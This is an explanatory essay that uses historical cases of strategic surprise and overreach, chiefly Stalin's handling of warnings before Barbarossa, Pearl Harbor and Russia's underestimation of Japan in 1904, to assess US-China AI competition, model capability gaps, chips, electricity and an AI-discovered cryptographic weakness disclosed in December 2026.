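# Strategic surprise and overreach in military history as analogies for great-power competition in AI

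## What strategic surprise and overreach mean, and the AI rivalry they are compared with

Strategic surprise and overreach are two recurring errors that states make in dealing with rivals. A state suffers strategic surprise when an event overturns its core assumptions about a rival and forces a major response. It overreaches when it takes on aims or commitments that its resources cannot sustain. Historians know both mainly from wars and the years before them. For example, Russian officers thought little of Japan before 1904, Stalin refused to believe that Germany would attack in 1941, and Japan decided later that year to fight the United States, which had a much larger economy. Now that the United States and China compete in artificial intelligence (AI), historians and strategists are revisiting these episodes to ask what the two governments can learn from them.

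Japan's air attack on the Hawaiian naval base at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 was both a strategic surprise for the United States and overreach by Japan, which started a war it could not sustain. A reader who considers the attack from the American side will probably conclude that a government should watch its rival more closely. The Japanese side suggests that a government under pressure may take a gamble it lacks the means to carry through. Someone who warns of an "AI Pearl Harbor" therefore needs to specify which error they mean in order to make an argument.

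### What makes a surprise strategic

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, draws on past cases to set four criteria that separate strategic surprises from the many that change little. The first concerns who gains the capability, since one that shifts power becomes a strategic concern when a rival gets it, even if the United States had it first. Second, the surprised party must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. Third, the disruption must run deep in at least one domain and upset its existing balance. Fourth, the event must call for a major response, such as new institutions or a large shift of resources.

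The surprised party in a strategic surprise is a decision maker, so an event can count as one even if many experts saw it coming. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek that shocked US policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers. The requirement of a major response is more troublesome because it makes the label depend on what the surprised government does next. They acknowledge this, calling the classification "somewhat discretionary". A government can turn a minor event into a strategic surprise by panicking over it, so the label doesn't prove that the response made sense.

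They also describe the conditions that favour surprise. An attacker may deceive, as Russia did when it passed off its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises. Observers may dismiss signs of an attack because they assume it will not happen. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968 in Vietnam, American analysts saw a Communist build-up but expected no major attack during the holiday. Leaders may be distracted. Agencies may fail to share what they know, as they did before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

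Technology can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Strategic technological surprise, as Langan Riekhof and Lin define it, is a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They find six points in the life of a technology at which this can happen:

- its emergence, when a breakthrough overturns what people thought possible, as the discovery of penicillin did in 1928;
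- its timing, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years before intelligence estimates had expected one;
- a new use for it, such as the hobby drones that soldiers in Ukraine fly to spot artillery targets and drop grenades;
- its spread, as with Facebook, which began as a network for college students and within a decade was a main source of news in many countries;
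- side effects that appear years later, such as the cancers that asbestos causes;
- its combination with other technologies, as when personal computers and smartphones brought the internet to ordinary people.

Langan Riekhof and Lin expect few shocks from the emergence of a technology itself, because academic papers, patents and commercial activity show early what is in development. They worry more about uses that nobody planned. The famous cases in military history concern a rival's attack or the moment a rival acquired a weapon, so they offer little guidance on slow effects like those of asbestos, which may matter more with AI.

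### Overreach and half-court tennis

Overreach is a mismatch between ends and means, so a state can correct it by aiming for less or by finding a way to achieve its aims with fewer resources. *Why Japan Lost*, a lecture by Paine, a historian at the US Naval War College, applies this to Japan in 1941. The Japanese army was already overextended in China, and from a Western perspective the sensible course was to scale down the objective or choose a less risky strategy, but Japan's leaders did neither. Paine distinguishes operational success, which means winning the battle at hand, from strategic success, which means achieving what the war was for. A state that confuses the two can keep winning past the culminating point of victory, the point beyond which it loses more than it gains by pressing on, often because third parties intervene.

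Paine rejects the explanation that such leaders were stupid, which in her view explains nothing. She criticises her fellow Americans for what she calls "half-court tennis": they analyse international affairs by asking what Americans did or failed to do, and take the answer as the cause of events. Yet as football fans, they study opposing teams down to the individual player. By her account, Americans expected hard fighting in the Iraq War from the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's elite troops. The Guard proved weak, and the long insurgency that followed surprised the Americans.

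The remedy is net assessment, which compares the political, economic, geographic and military strengths and weaknesses of all sides. It most often goes wrong through mirror imaging, which is predicting a rival's behaviour from what one would do in its place. Countries other than the United States also neglect net assessment and fall into mirror imaging. Japan's army and navy moved into French Indochina without studying how other countries might react, and the United States responded with a complete oil embargo.

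Paine adds culture to the usual factors, and this is the weakest part of her method. She concedes that culture is amorphous as well as important. Passages from an eighteenth-century samurai text fit Japanese conduct in 1941 well enough in hindsight, but choosing the right passages in 1940 would have been harder. The more modest half of her advice, to consider what the other side will do, needs no theory of culture. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that exercises in which people act out an adversary's decisions fail when the players know too little about its outlook, because they end up playing themselves. An American official makes the same mistake by asking only whether export controls (government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them) are tight enough, and not what Chinese engineers will do without the chips.

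Fear of the future plays a part in many of these cases. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state believes it can act and after which it expects to be weaker. A state in that position may start a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Even states that do not want to attack can frighten each other through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others feel threatened and they respond in kind. Whether a gamble succeeds also depends a good deal on the opponent. Paine calls an opponent whose mistakes make a risky plan succeed a "cooperative adversary". The term is useful when planners propose to repeat a bold plan that worked once, because the first success may have depended on the opponent's mistakes.

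### Who argues from these cases

Paine teaches a way of studying any opponent. Other scholars look for a past period that resembles the present, and since 2016 they have had a base at Harvard in the Applied History Project, which Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson founded. In *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026), on the site Kritik Bakis, Elizabeth Samet, a professor of English at West Point, traces the project's origins to Ernest May's 1973 book *"Lessons" of the Past*. The book became known for its warning about how some American leaders had seen another Hitler in Ho Chi Minh, the leader of North Vietnam, and so viewed any accommodation with him as a repeat of the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938. In the vocabulary of analogy, Munich was the source case, the past event from which people argued, and Vietnam was the target case, the present situation to which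 they applied it. May thought that analogies could supply criteria for a choice but should not dictate it.

Ferguson, who now chairs a working group on applied history at Hoover, makes one of the most direct comparisons with AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). He likens the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He grants that the analogy is imperfect. One large difference is that the Soviet Union had no bomb in those years, whereas Chinese developers already sell models that trail the best American ones by months. Ferguson had also pointed out, on a World Economic Forum podcast in February 2026, that the American and Chinese economies are far more connected than the American and Soviet economies ever were.

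The British military historian Hew Strachan is warier of patterns. In an interview at the US Army War College, published as Strachan, Deveraux and colleagues' *Arms Races and the Decision to go to War* (2026), he examines how successive arms races since about 1850 ended. He considers it "a fool's errand" to describe an international order as if it would stay stable. He thinks the hard part is recognising which changes are dramatic and important, and "we're very bad at doing it".

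### The historical cases by date

Comparisons with AI draw on a fairly small stock of episodes:

- 1904–05: Japan attacks the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, in north-eastern China, and wins the war that follows.
- 1931–45: Japan seizes Manchuria, begins a full-scale war against China in 1937 and cannot bring it to an end.
- 1930s–1942: Britain faces Germany in Europe and Japan in Asia with forces too small for both, and loses Singapore in February 1942.
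- 1939–45: fear of a German atomic bomb spurs British and American work on one. Germany never comes close.
- June 1941: Germany invades the Soviet Union after Stalin has discounted repeated warnings.
- December 1941: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor.
- 1957–61: the Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans come to believe in a "missile gap" in Soviet favour that does not exist.
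- 1979–91: the Soviet Union invades Afghanistan, struggles under the cost of its military commitments and finally breaks up.
- November 1983: a NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarms Soviet officials who already fear a surprise nuclear attack.

### The AI rivalry in December 2026

The US government has described its AI rivalry with China as a race. Its July 2025 action plan was titled *Winning the AI Race*, and according to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Many people see the goal as superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and Ferguson thinks the United States is likely to get there first. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, reject the idea of a race. They compared how officials and online publics in both countries talked about DeepSeek, and concluded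 that claims about a race are used to justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. That is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but firms still compete while the two presidents discuss AI at their meetings, and outsiders can partly measure that competition.

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main Chinese competitors include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and that the OpenAI and Google models it lists scored 53. Kimi also passed the current models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and the American company Meta, according to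 *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) expresses the gap between models in days rather than index points, which do not show how long a rival needs to catch up. For each major open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download), Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on the scale he used. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier.

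The 93-day lag includes the 29 days since Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. It was 64 days on that date, and 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use the model. Raschka was also comparing open models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. He points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, published papers and products give less notice of a new capability than Langan Riekhof and Lin suppose.

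Most other estimates are longer. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relayed that estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Dan Wang of Hoover put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, without saying how he arrived at it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper end and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure does not contradict the others, because a small percentage can still represent several months of work. The published figures can be used to support calling the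 gap either trivial or comfortable.

The American advantage in chips is much clearer. Wang credits the United States with roughly seven times China's computing capacity, says the gap is widening, and expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Chinese laboratories are also under pressure from their government to buy domestic chips. Ferguson at one point cites an eleven-fold American advantage, but the figure is a projection by Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, and it holds only if Washington tightens its restrictions. China is making some progress, however. Li (2026), reporting for the state-run Global Times in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, visited a computing centre in Zhengzhou with 100,000 domestically made processor cards. The centre could reportedly meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand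 if it only ran finished models.

China, however, leads in electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times the American figure, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US* (2026). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has installed in total. American data centres are waiting for grid connections, and a new transmission line in an advanced economy can take four to eight years. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap", but it has a reason to make the gap sound alarming because it is asking the US government to speed up the building of power plants. Spare electricity is of limited use to a laboratory that cannot get chips. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, on the assumption that it might solve the chip problem. He has since changed his mind, and the first reason he gives is the growing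 shortage of computing capacity.

The United States also has the advantage in capital. By Wang's count it has a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars and China has none, and American laboratories can earn far more from their models. When he wrote, China's main share index had fallen by 12 percent over the year, while American shares had risen by around 10 percent. However, American companies still need to earn a return on what they invest. Ferguson takes a high estimate, that the largest American technology companies may invest $9 trillion over five years, and calculates that a 10 percent return would mean $900 billion of profit a year. That would take about $2.7 trillion in revenue, which he finds ambitious, "to say the least".

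## Why warnings are received and not acted on: the Soviet Union in 1941 and the United States at Pearl Harbor

A government acts on a warning only after five steps, and states have failed at each of them. Somebody has to collect the information, pick it out from everything else that comes in, work out what it means and deliver it to a person with authority, who then has to decide what to do.

Governments can stop collecting intelligence for reasons that have little to do with the enemy. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, recounts in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that CIA analysts had no photographs and wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles on the island, since it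 had never done anything like that before.

Sorting intelligence reports requires people who can read them, and *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (Bar, 2025) notes that before the war American eavesdropping on Japan depended on a handful of linguists, and until 1937 on only one. Warnings can also be misinterpreted, delivered too late or disregarded. In 1973, Israeli intelligence mistook Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war for an exercise. American intelligence accepted that reading and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation. On the morning of 7 December 1941, the US Army sent its last warning to Hawaii by commercial telegraph, and the commander there received it after the attack. In 2022, Ukraine's leadership received an American and British warning of the Russian invasion, including the planned date, and chose to disregard it, according to *Strategic Surprise*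 (Barnea, 2025).

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Operation Barbarossa, is harder to explain than most of these cases because accurate warnings reached Stalin, the one person who could act on them.

### What reached Stalin

Soviet foreign intelligence had barely recovered from Stalin's purges. Fitin, who ran the service from May 1939, described the damage in a 1970 memoir, translated as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Fitin, 2015). Moscow recalled almost all its station chiefs from abroad in 1938 and 1939, and many of them fell victim to the purges. Fitin then struggled to find officers who knew foreign languages. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, adds that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940.

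The service nonetheless had two excellent sources in Berlin. Hill (2010), in *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?*, gives their code names as "Starshina", at air force headquarters, and "Korsikanets", in the economics ministry. During April 1941 both reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack. Winston Churchill also warned Stalin that German tank divisions were moving towards southern Poland, but did not tell him that the information came from broken German codes. Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, a review of David Murphy's book of the same name, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941.

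The warnings Stalin received gave different dates for the German attack. An account on the history site Weapons and Warfare lists at least fourteen dates from his informants, the earliest in March 1941. By 21 June nearly all had passed. Kirill Anderson, interviewed for *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, also thinks the open question in Moscow was when Germany would attack, since everybody knew it was preparing for war. Each date that passed without an attack gave anyone reading the reports as they arrived another reason to doubt the next one.

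Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, graded much of this material. On 20 March he advised that reports that war was unavoidable that spring must be disinformation from British and German intelligence. By 5 May, as Hill shows, he was counting 103 to 107 German divisions near the border and expecting more. In June he put the number at 120 to 122, with another 122 to 126 facing Britain. Germany and its allies actually had around 200 divisions in the east, 154 of them German. Golikov's undercount was especially harmful because it made the German army look evenly divided, as if Hitler had yet to choose between his two enemies.

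Golikov had reason to be careful. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and was shot in October 1941. Steury, following Murphy, says that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions, and prospered. The historian Geoffrey Roberts disagrees about the effect, maintaining in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (2018) that Stalin saw plenty of intelligence that contradicted him and never stopped it from coming, although he sometimes reacted with abuse. Golikov's papers of March and May partly support both views. They gave the leadership the growing count of divisions, but their judgement of what the divisions were for leaned towards what Stalin wanted to hear.

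On 16 June Fitin's Berlin station reported Hitler's final decision to attack, and the next day Stalin summoned Fitin and his superior to the Kremlin. Without offering them a seat, Stalin asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that he was a German who shared their politics, worked in the Air Ministry and had given no cause for doubt. After a long pause Stalin said "Disinformation!" and dismissed them. Fitin had vouched for the report, but an hour later he was wondering whether his agent had made a mistake, and he cabled Berlin from his office to have the report checked.

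Fitin remembers the message as naming 22 June exactly, but he wrote almost thirty years later, with the reputation of his service at stake. The list of dates in Weapons and Warfare gives a vaguer "June 22–25" for a report of 16 June, a range that includes the day Germany invaded.

### What he thought it meant

Stalin reasoned from three true beliefs. Britain wanted the Soviet Union and Germany to fight each other, so he concluded that the warnings were British provocations. Germany was short of raw materials, so he concluded that Hitler would not endanger his Soviet supplies. Germany had lost the First World War by fighting on two fronts, so he concluded that no German leader would attack in the east before defeating Britain. Roberts describes Stalin as projecting his own rationality onto Hitler, which is known in net assessment as mirror imaging.

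German planners could not hide millions of men, so they offered false explanations for the build-up. Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, describes two operations that began in February 1941, Shark and Harpoon, which simulated preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway. A foreign observer could wrongly conclude that Hitler was still undecided, that the build-up in the east was a feint or a guard for the German rear, or that he was about to use it to extort economic and political concessions. German officials spread rumours of a coming ultimatum, including a demand for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Murphy also prints two letters in which Hitler assured Stalin, on his honour as head of state, that he would not attack. Steury allows that some historians may doubt the letters are authentic.

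The rule for updating odds explains why this worked so well. The odds of an attack after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the report if an attack is coming divided by its probability if no attack is coming. A country is about as likely to mass an army on the border for blackmail as for an invasion, so the ratio is close to one. A hundred reports of troop movements then leave the odds roughly where the first report left them. The observer needs evidence that is likely under only one of the two explanations.

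Evidence that Germany was preparing to attack rather than present demands arrived in the last two days. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga telephoned Moscow to say that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing loading or unloading. On the evening of 21 June a Soviet spy in the German embassy reported that its staff had orders to move into the building and that they all expected war that night. German soldiers were taking down their own barbed wire. A state about to present demands has little reason to do any of this, and no ultimatum had come. Stalin let the ships go because detaining them might give Hitler a pretext.

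That night the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of staff, Georgy Zhukov, brought Stalin news of a German deserter who said the attack would start in the morning. They also brought a draft order for the leading troops to man their positions on the border. Stalin substituted a weaker order which, according to Ziemke, told commanders to expect provocations and possible sudden blows, and to take no other measures without special orders. Zhukov later recalled that everyone in the room remembered the purges, and that openly contradicting Stalin could mean being taken "to have coffee with Beria", his chief of secret police.

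Within days the Germans destroyed most of the Soviet mechanised forces and air power, including many aircraft still on the ground, and encircled hundreds of thousands of soldiers. It is uncertain how much of this better use of the warnings would have prevented. Hill puts a large part of the blame on where the Red Army stood and how it planned to fight. Its mobilisation plan assigned 6.5 million men to the west, but on 22 June it had only 2.9 million there. The rear echelon was too far back to support the front one. Soviet planners also assumed a period of border fighting before the main forces met, which would have given them time to correct these problems. With a day's notice, the Soviets could have dispersed their aircraft and put men in their trenches, but they could not have moved their armies.

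### Deceived, self-deceived or buying time

Historians still disagree about what Stalin believed, and the papers may never settle it. Those who stress German deception can point out that his suspicions were reasonable. Weapons and Warfare states this view best, saying he was right that disinformation had contaminated his intelligence but had no idea which parts. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin discusses the false reports that Germany fed to Soviet spies.

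Others think Stalin himself was mostly responsible for the failure to act on the warnings. In Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues' *Roundtable XX-30* (2019), Gabriel Gorodetsky argues that Stalin saw Hitler as a mirror image of himself and that his policy of appeasement skewed the judgement of the analysts below him. Haslam doubts that "rational" describes a man who wiped out two-thirds of his officer corps while Hitler was bidding for mastery of Europe. Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, whose book Roberts criticises, emphasise Stalin's psychology, particularly his paranoia and strong need for certainty.

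Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, always insisted that the Soviet leadership had been playing for time. He told an interviewer that they knew war was coming, knew they were weaker than Germany, and that Stalin did not expect to match the Germans before 1943. In Molotov's view, heeding the warnings would have given Hitler an excuse to attack sooner. This account is convenient for a survivor of Stalin's government, but Stalin's conduct partly supports it. In the spring he moved troops west and approved a partial mobilisation, and in May his generals drew up a plan for a pre-emptive strike, which he did not carry out. Roberts concludes that Stalin gambled on a longer peace because he thought that being wrong about the date would do little harm. He and his generals trusted the Red Army to hold the border whenever Germany attacked.

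The British had better codebreakers and no dictator, but they made much the same mistake. Gorodetsky points out that until the end of May 1941 neither British intelligence nor Churchill fully grasped how likely the war was. They too took the German deployment for pressure ahead of negotiations. That counts against explanations that rest on Stalin's personality, at least for the spring. It does not excuse his conduct in the last two days before the invasion, when the evidence pointed much more clearly to war and he still held his troops back from their positions. Molotov's defence is also weakest for those two days, since delay could gain nothing once the attack was hours away.

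Simply trusting his spies would have been the wrong policy for Stalin, because a leader who believed every report would still suffer surprises, along with many false alarms. Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* also examines how Stalin handled reports on the American atomic bomb. He kept his distance from those as well, and according to a summary of the chapter, he was right in that case.

### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

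Less than six months later Japan, which was running out of oil, attacked the American fleet in Hawaii. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) shifted attention from a shortage of information, which early writers on surprise attacks had tended to blame, to the difficulty of separating signals from noise. Signals are evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading material that arrives with them. American officials had signals but far more noise, and only someone who already knows what happened can tell the two apart with confidence.

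The officers in Hawaii received warnings, but none that identified Pearl Harbor as the target or gave a date. On 27 November the Navy Department sent the Pacific Fleet a "war warning" that named only targets in South-East Asia. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack two radar operators detected the incoming planes, but the officer they reported to assumed they were the American bombers due from California.

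Later scholars studied other attacks and came to distrust the emphasis on noise. As Barnea summarises their work, reliable warning was available before Barbarossa, before China's attack in Korea in 1950 and before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but officials misread it. In 1973 Israel's chief of military intelligence was certain that Egypt could not risk crossing the Suez Canal. His analysts could see the armies on both fronts, but they explained the Egyptian one as a routine exercise and the Syrian one as fear of an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down twelve Syrian aircraft on 13 September. Israel began to mobilise only after a confidant of the Egyptian president explicitly warned it the night before the war.

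The two accounts suggest different remedies. If noise is the problem, a state should invest in better ways to sort information, but if a fixed idea is the problem, it needs people who are free to challenge that idea. Yet reports usually look like noise because of a fixed idea. Brenner notes that high-ranking officers refused in 1941 to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they found the scenario too improbable. Bar accordingly groups Pearl Harbor with 1973 as a misreading of a known threat. The Soviet Union had both problems before Barbarossa, since the fourteen dates created noise and were sorted according to a theory about Hitler.

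### Can such failures be abolished?

The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that reforms cannot eliminate intelligence failures. He thought that the leaders who used intelligence usually made the fatal errors, rather than the people who collected it, and that every reform creates its own problems. Leaders soon stop listening to analysts who always report the worst case, and an official devil's advocate becomes a formality. Evidence about a rival's intentions is inherently ambiguous, so the people who interpret it will sometimes get it wrong.

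In *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, Azar Gat lists thirteen wars of the twentieth century that began with a surprise attack and claims that these were all the attempts ever made. All thirteen succeeded. He infers that closed minds and groupthink cannot be the main explanation, because the attacks succeeded regardless of the personalities involved. But an attacker who learns that the other side is ready can postpone or cancel, so the list omits attacks that were called off and would contain few successful warnings. Gat sees this flaw but does not remove it. His list shows that attackers who went ahead were good judges of when their victims were unready.

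Gat also repeats a story from Eli Zeira, the Israeli intelligence chief of 1973, in which a red parrot predicts war every day, a blue parrot predicts peace, and the blue one is right for thousands of days. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a thousand, and a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of quiet days. Over a thousand days it will raise about fifty false alarms and one true one. About 98 percent of the alarms from even this excellent system are therefore false, so officials who learn to ignore them are responding sensibly to experience.

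Barnea, replying to Gat, argues that governments should weigh the damage an attack would do as well as its probability. With the figures above, an alert is justified if the damage it prevents is more than about fifty times the burden it imposes. That condition surely held for Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked. Officers thought an attack improbable and did not order even a standard dawn alert, which would have taken little effort. By the same reasoning, Stalin deserves more credit than his critics usually give him. He believed that manning the border could itself start the war, so he saw an alert as a serious risk. Weighing the two helps a government only if it has correctly judged both the damage an attack would do and the burden and risk of an alert.

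Barnea's argument is weaker when he turns to successes. His main example is the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, which he says Israel's Mossad foresaw a year ahead. But Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, includes the Israelis among the services the revolution surprised. Barnea also points to the continual reforms of American intelligence, but those did not prevent the surprise attacks of 2001. The American warning about Ukraine in 2022 is a better example, since it was correct almost to the day. Gat suspects that it came from a well-placed source in Moscow and owed little to better analysis.

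His most useful example is the Golan Heights in 1973. The analysts still said that no war was coming, but commanders looked at the Syrian tanks and sent an armoured brigade anyway, raising the number of Israeli tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits that decision, along with the earlier forward placement of a reserve brigade, with saving the Golan. The army did not have to guess Syria's intentions correctly because it had taken some precautions in case the guess was wrong. Betts may be right that surprise cannot be abolished, but a state can still prepare in advance to limit the damage.

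### Whether AI changes this

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner 2025), an article in *International Security*, argues that AI will not solve most of the problem, even if it could read and remember everything and had no fear of Beria. Much of the necessary data is missing, secret or forged, and rivals will use AI of their own to forge more. A model learns from the past, but the most damaging surprises are things a rival has never done. Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts. Even a perfect analyst would have to report to somebody like Stalin. In his 2026 essay, Brenner adds that governments will run many AI systems that disagree, and that if the systems ever did agree, their consensus would make surprise more likely.

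Brenner's case against prediction has held up less well than his other arguments. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest between people and machines, which no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 in spring 2025. Machines trained on the past now forecast about as well as the best people, who also learned from the past. The Cuban example does little to support Brenner's case against prediction by machines, because the analysts who made that mistake were human.

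Brenner concedes that AI will improve short-term political forecasting, and these results don't refute his claim about surprise. In a forecasting contest, someone writes the questions first, and the American officers who refused to play the Pearl Harbor wargame would never have written one about that attack. Contests also reward accuracy averaged over many questions, so a forecaster can do very well while giving a low probability to the one attack that matters. Contest forecasters also don't have to persuade a dictator. The results therefore bear mainly on interpretation, one of the five steps.

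AI could help a good deal with the earlier ones. Machine translation would have eased the shortage of Japanese linguists, and Bar suggests using AI to flag trends in places that no agency has been told to watch. It could also generate thousands of the improbable questions, though somebody would have to choose which ones deserve a response. Relying on the same few systems creates a newer danger. In 1973, American and Israeli analysts reassured each other because one group had borrowed its view from the other. Agencies that all consult the same two or three frontier models could likewise agree only because their views came from the same source.

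### A surprise announced before anyone used it

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took the unusual step of issuing a warning about a danger they had discovered themselves. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published three days later, the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret.

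This has most of the marks of a strategic technological surprise. A breakthrough upset an assumption that banks, armies and governments rely on, and it calls for a large response. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect papers and patents to give early notice, but there was none here because the discovery came from unreleased models. The outside world heard of it only when the companies and the government chose to disclose it. If a Chinese laboratory had made the same discovery and told only its own government, Washington might have learned of it from the damage. The companies allude to this possibility when they write that "American labs are not the only research labs."

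Collection and interpretation had gone well, which left delivery and decision, and delivery was a little muddled. The three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat in their notice, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice the same day, described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Recipients are also in something like Stalin's position when Churchill warned him, because the warning comes from parties with their own interests who cannot reveal how they know without giving away something dangerous.

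But acting on this warning is much easier than it was for Stalin. The remedy, post-quantum standards, already exists. These standards rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the findings do not affect them. A bank that switches to them needlessly loses some money but provokes nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. Many other organisations will be slower, and even a prompt switch does not protect messages that an opponent has already recorded.

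The announcement also reached Beijing. Chinese officials now know that weaknesses exist and that the American government has been told about them, and Chinese researchers know that searching for them is worth the effort. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is plausible, and if so, the value of the warning depends on whether defenders replace the old cryptography before somebody else repeats the discovery.

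## How a rival is underrated: Russia and Japan before 1904

Stalin knew that Germany had a dangerous army, but he doubted that it would attack in 1941. Russia's rulers before 1904 made the more basic mistake of thinking that Japan could not beat them. Russia had about 130 million people and Japan 47 million. Until the 1890s, Westerners in Japan's treaty ports were subject to their own countries' laws rather than Japan's, so Japan did not look like a great power. Yet Japan won nearly every battle of the war that began in February 1904, and in May 1905 it destroyed a fleet that Russia had sent halfway around the world.

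Paine, in *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China*, blames "a gross underestimation of the enemy" and traces it partly to racism. By her account, the Russians at first intended to change the government in Tokyo, though she cannot see how they planned to get there. Their professional commander, General Kuropatkin, wanted to retreat inland and stretch the Japanese supply lines before fighting. Aristocrats with influence at court insisted on fighting at once because they would not give ground to people they considered racial inferiors. When Tsar Nicholas II had toured Japan as heir to the throne, a man had attacked him with a sword and left him with a scar. Paine does not claim that this influenced his policy, and it would be hard to prove.

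Contempt cannot be the whole explanation, because Paine also says that Japan's victory over China in 1895 alarmed the Russians. They turned their attention from Europe to Asia and began an arms race with Japan, which they would have had little reason to do if they considered it negligible. Russia's leaders could have felt both contempt and alarm if they worried about how many ships Japan had but never considered how well the Japanese fought.

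### What Russia could have learned

Japan fought China in 1894–95 over control of Korea. It defeated the Chinese army at Pyongyang and the Chinese fleet off the Yalu River, then landed troops and took the naval base at Port Arthur from the land side. Paine says British, French and American observers studied this war closely but the Russians apparently did not. Ten years later Japanese armies used much the same routes, because the geography had not changed.

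A Russian officer who had studied Japan's war with China in 1894–95 would have known where to meet a Japanese advance. Defenders on the far bank of the Yalu can make a crossing deadly, and the mountain passes beyond it are just as dangerous for an advancing army. The naval base at Port Arthur stands at the end of a peninsula that narrows to a thin neck near the commercial port of Dalny. An army that takes the neck cuts off the base and gains a harbour and a railway to supply its advance north. According to Paine, the Russians did not prepare properly at any of these places, and the Japanese broke through them all. Her evidence is indirect, since she infers the poor preparation from how the Russians fought. But it is still better evidence that they underrated Japan than the remarks of courtiers, because it concerns preparations they needed to make and didn't.

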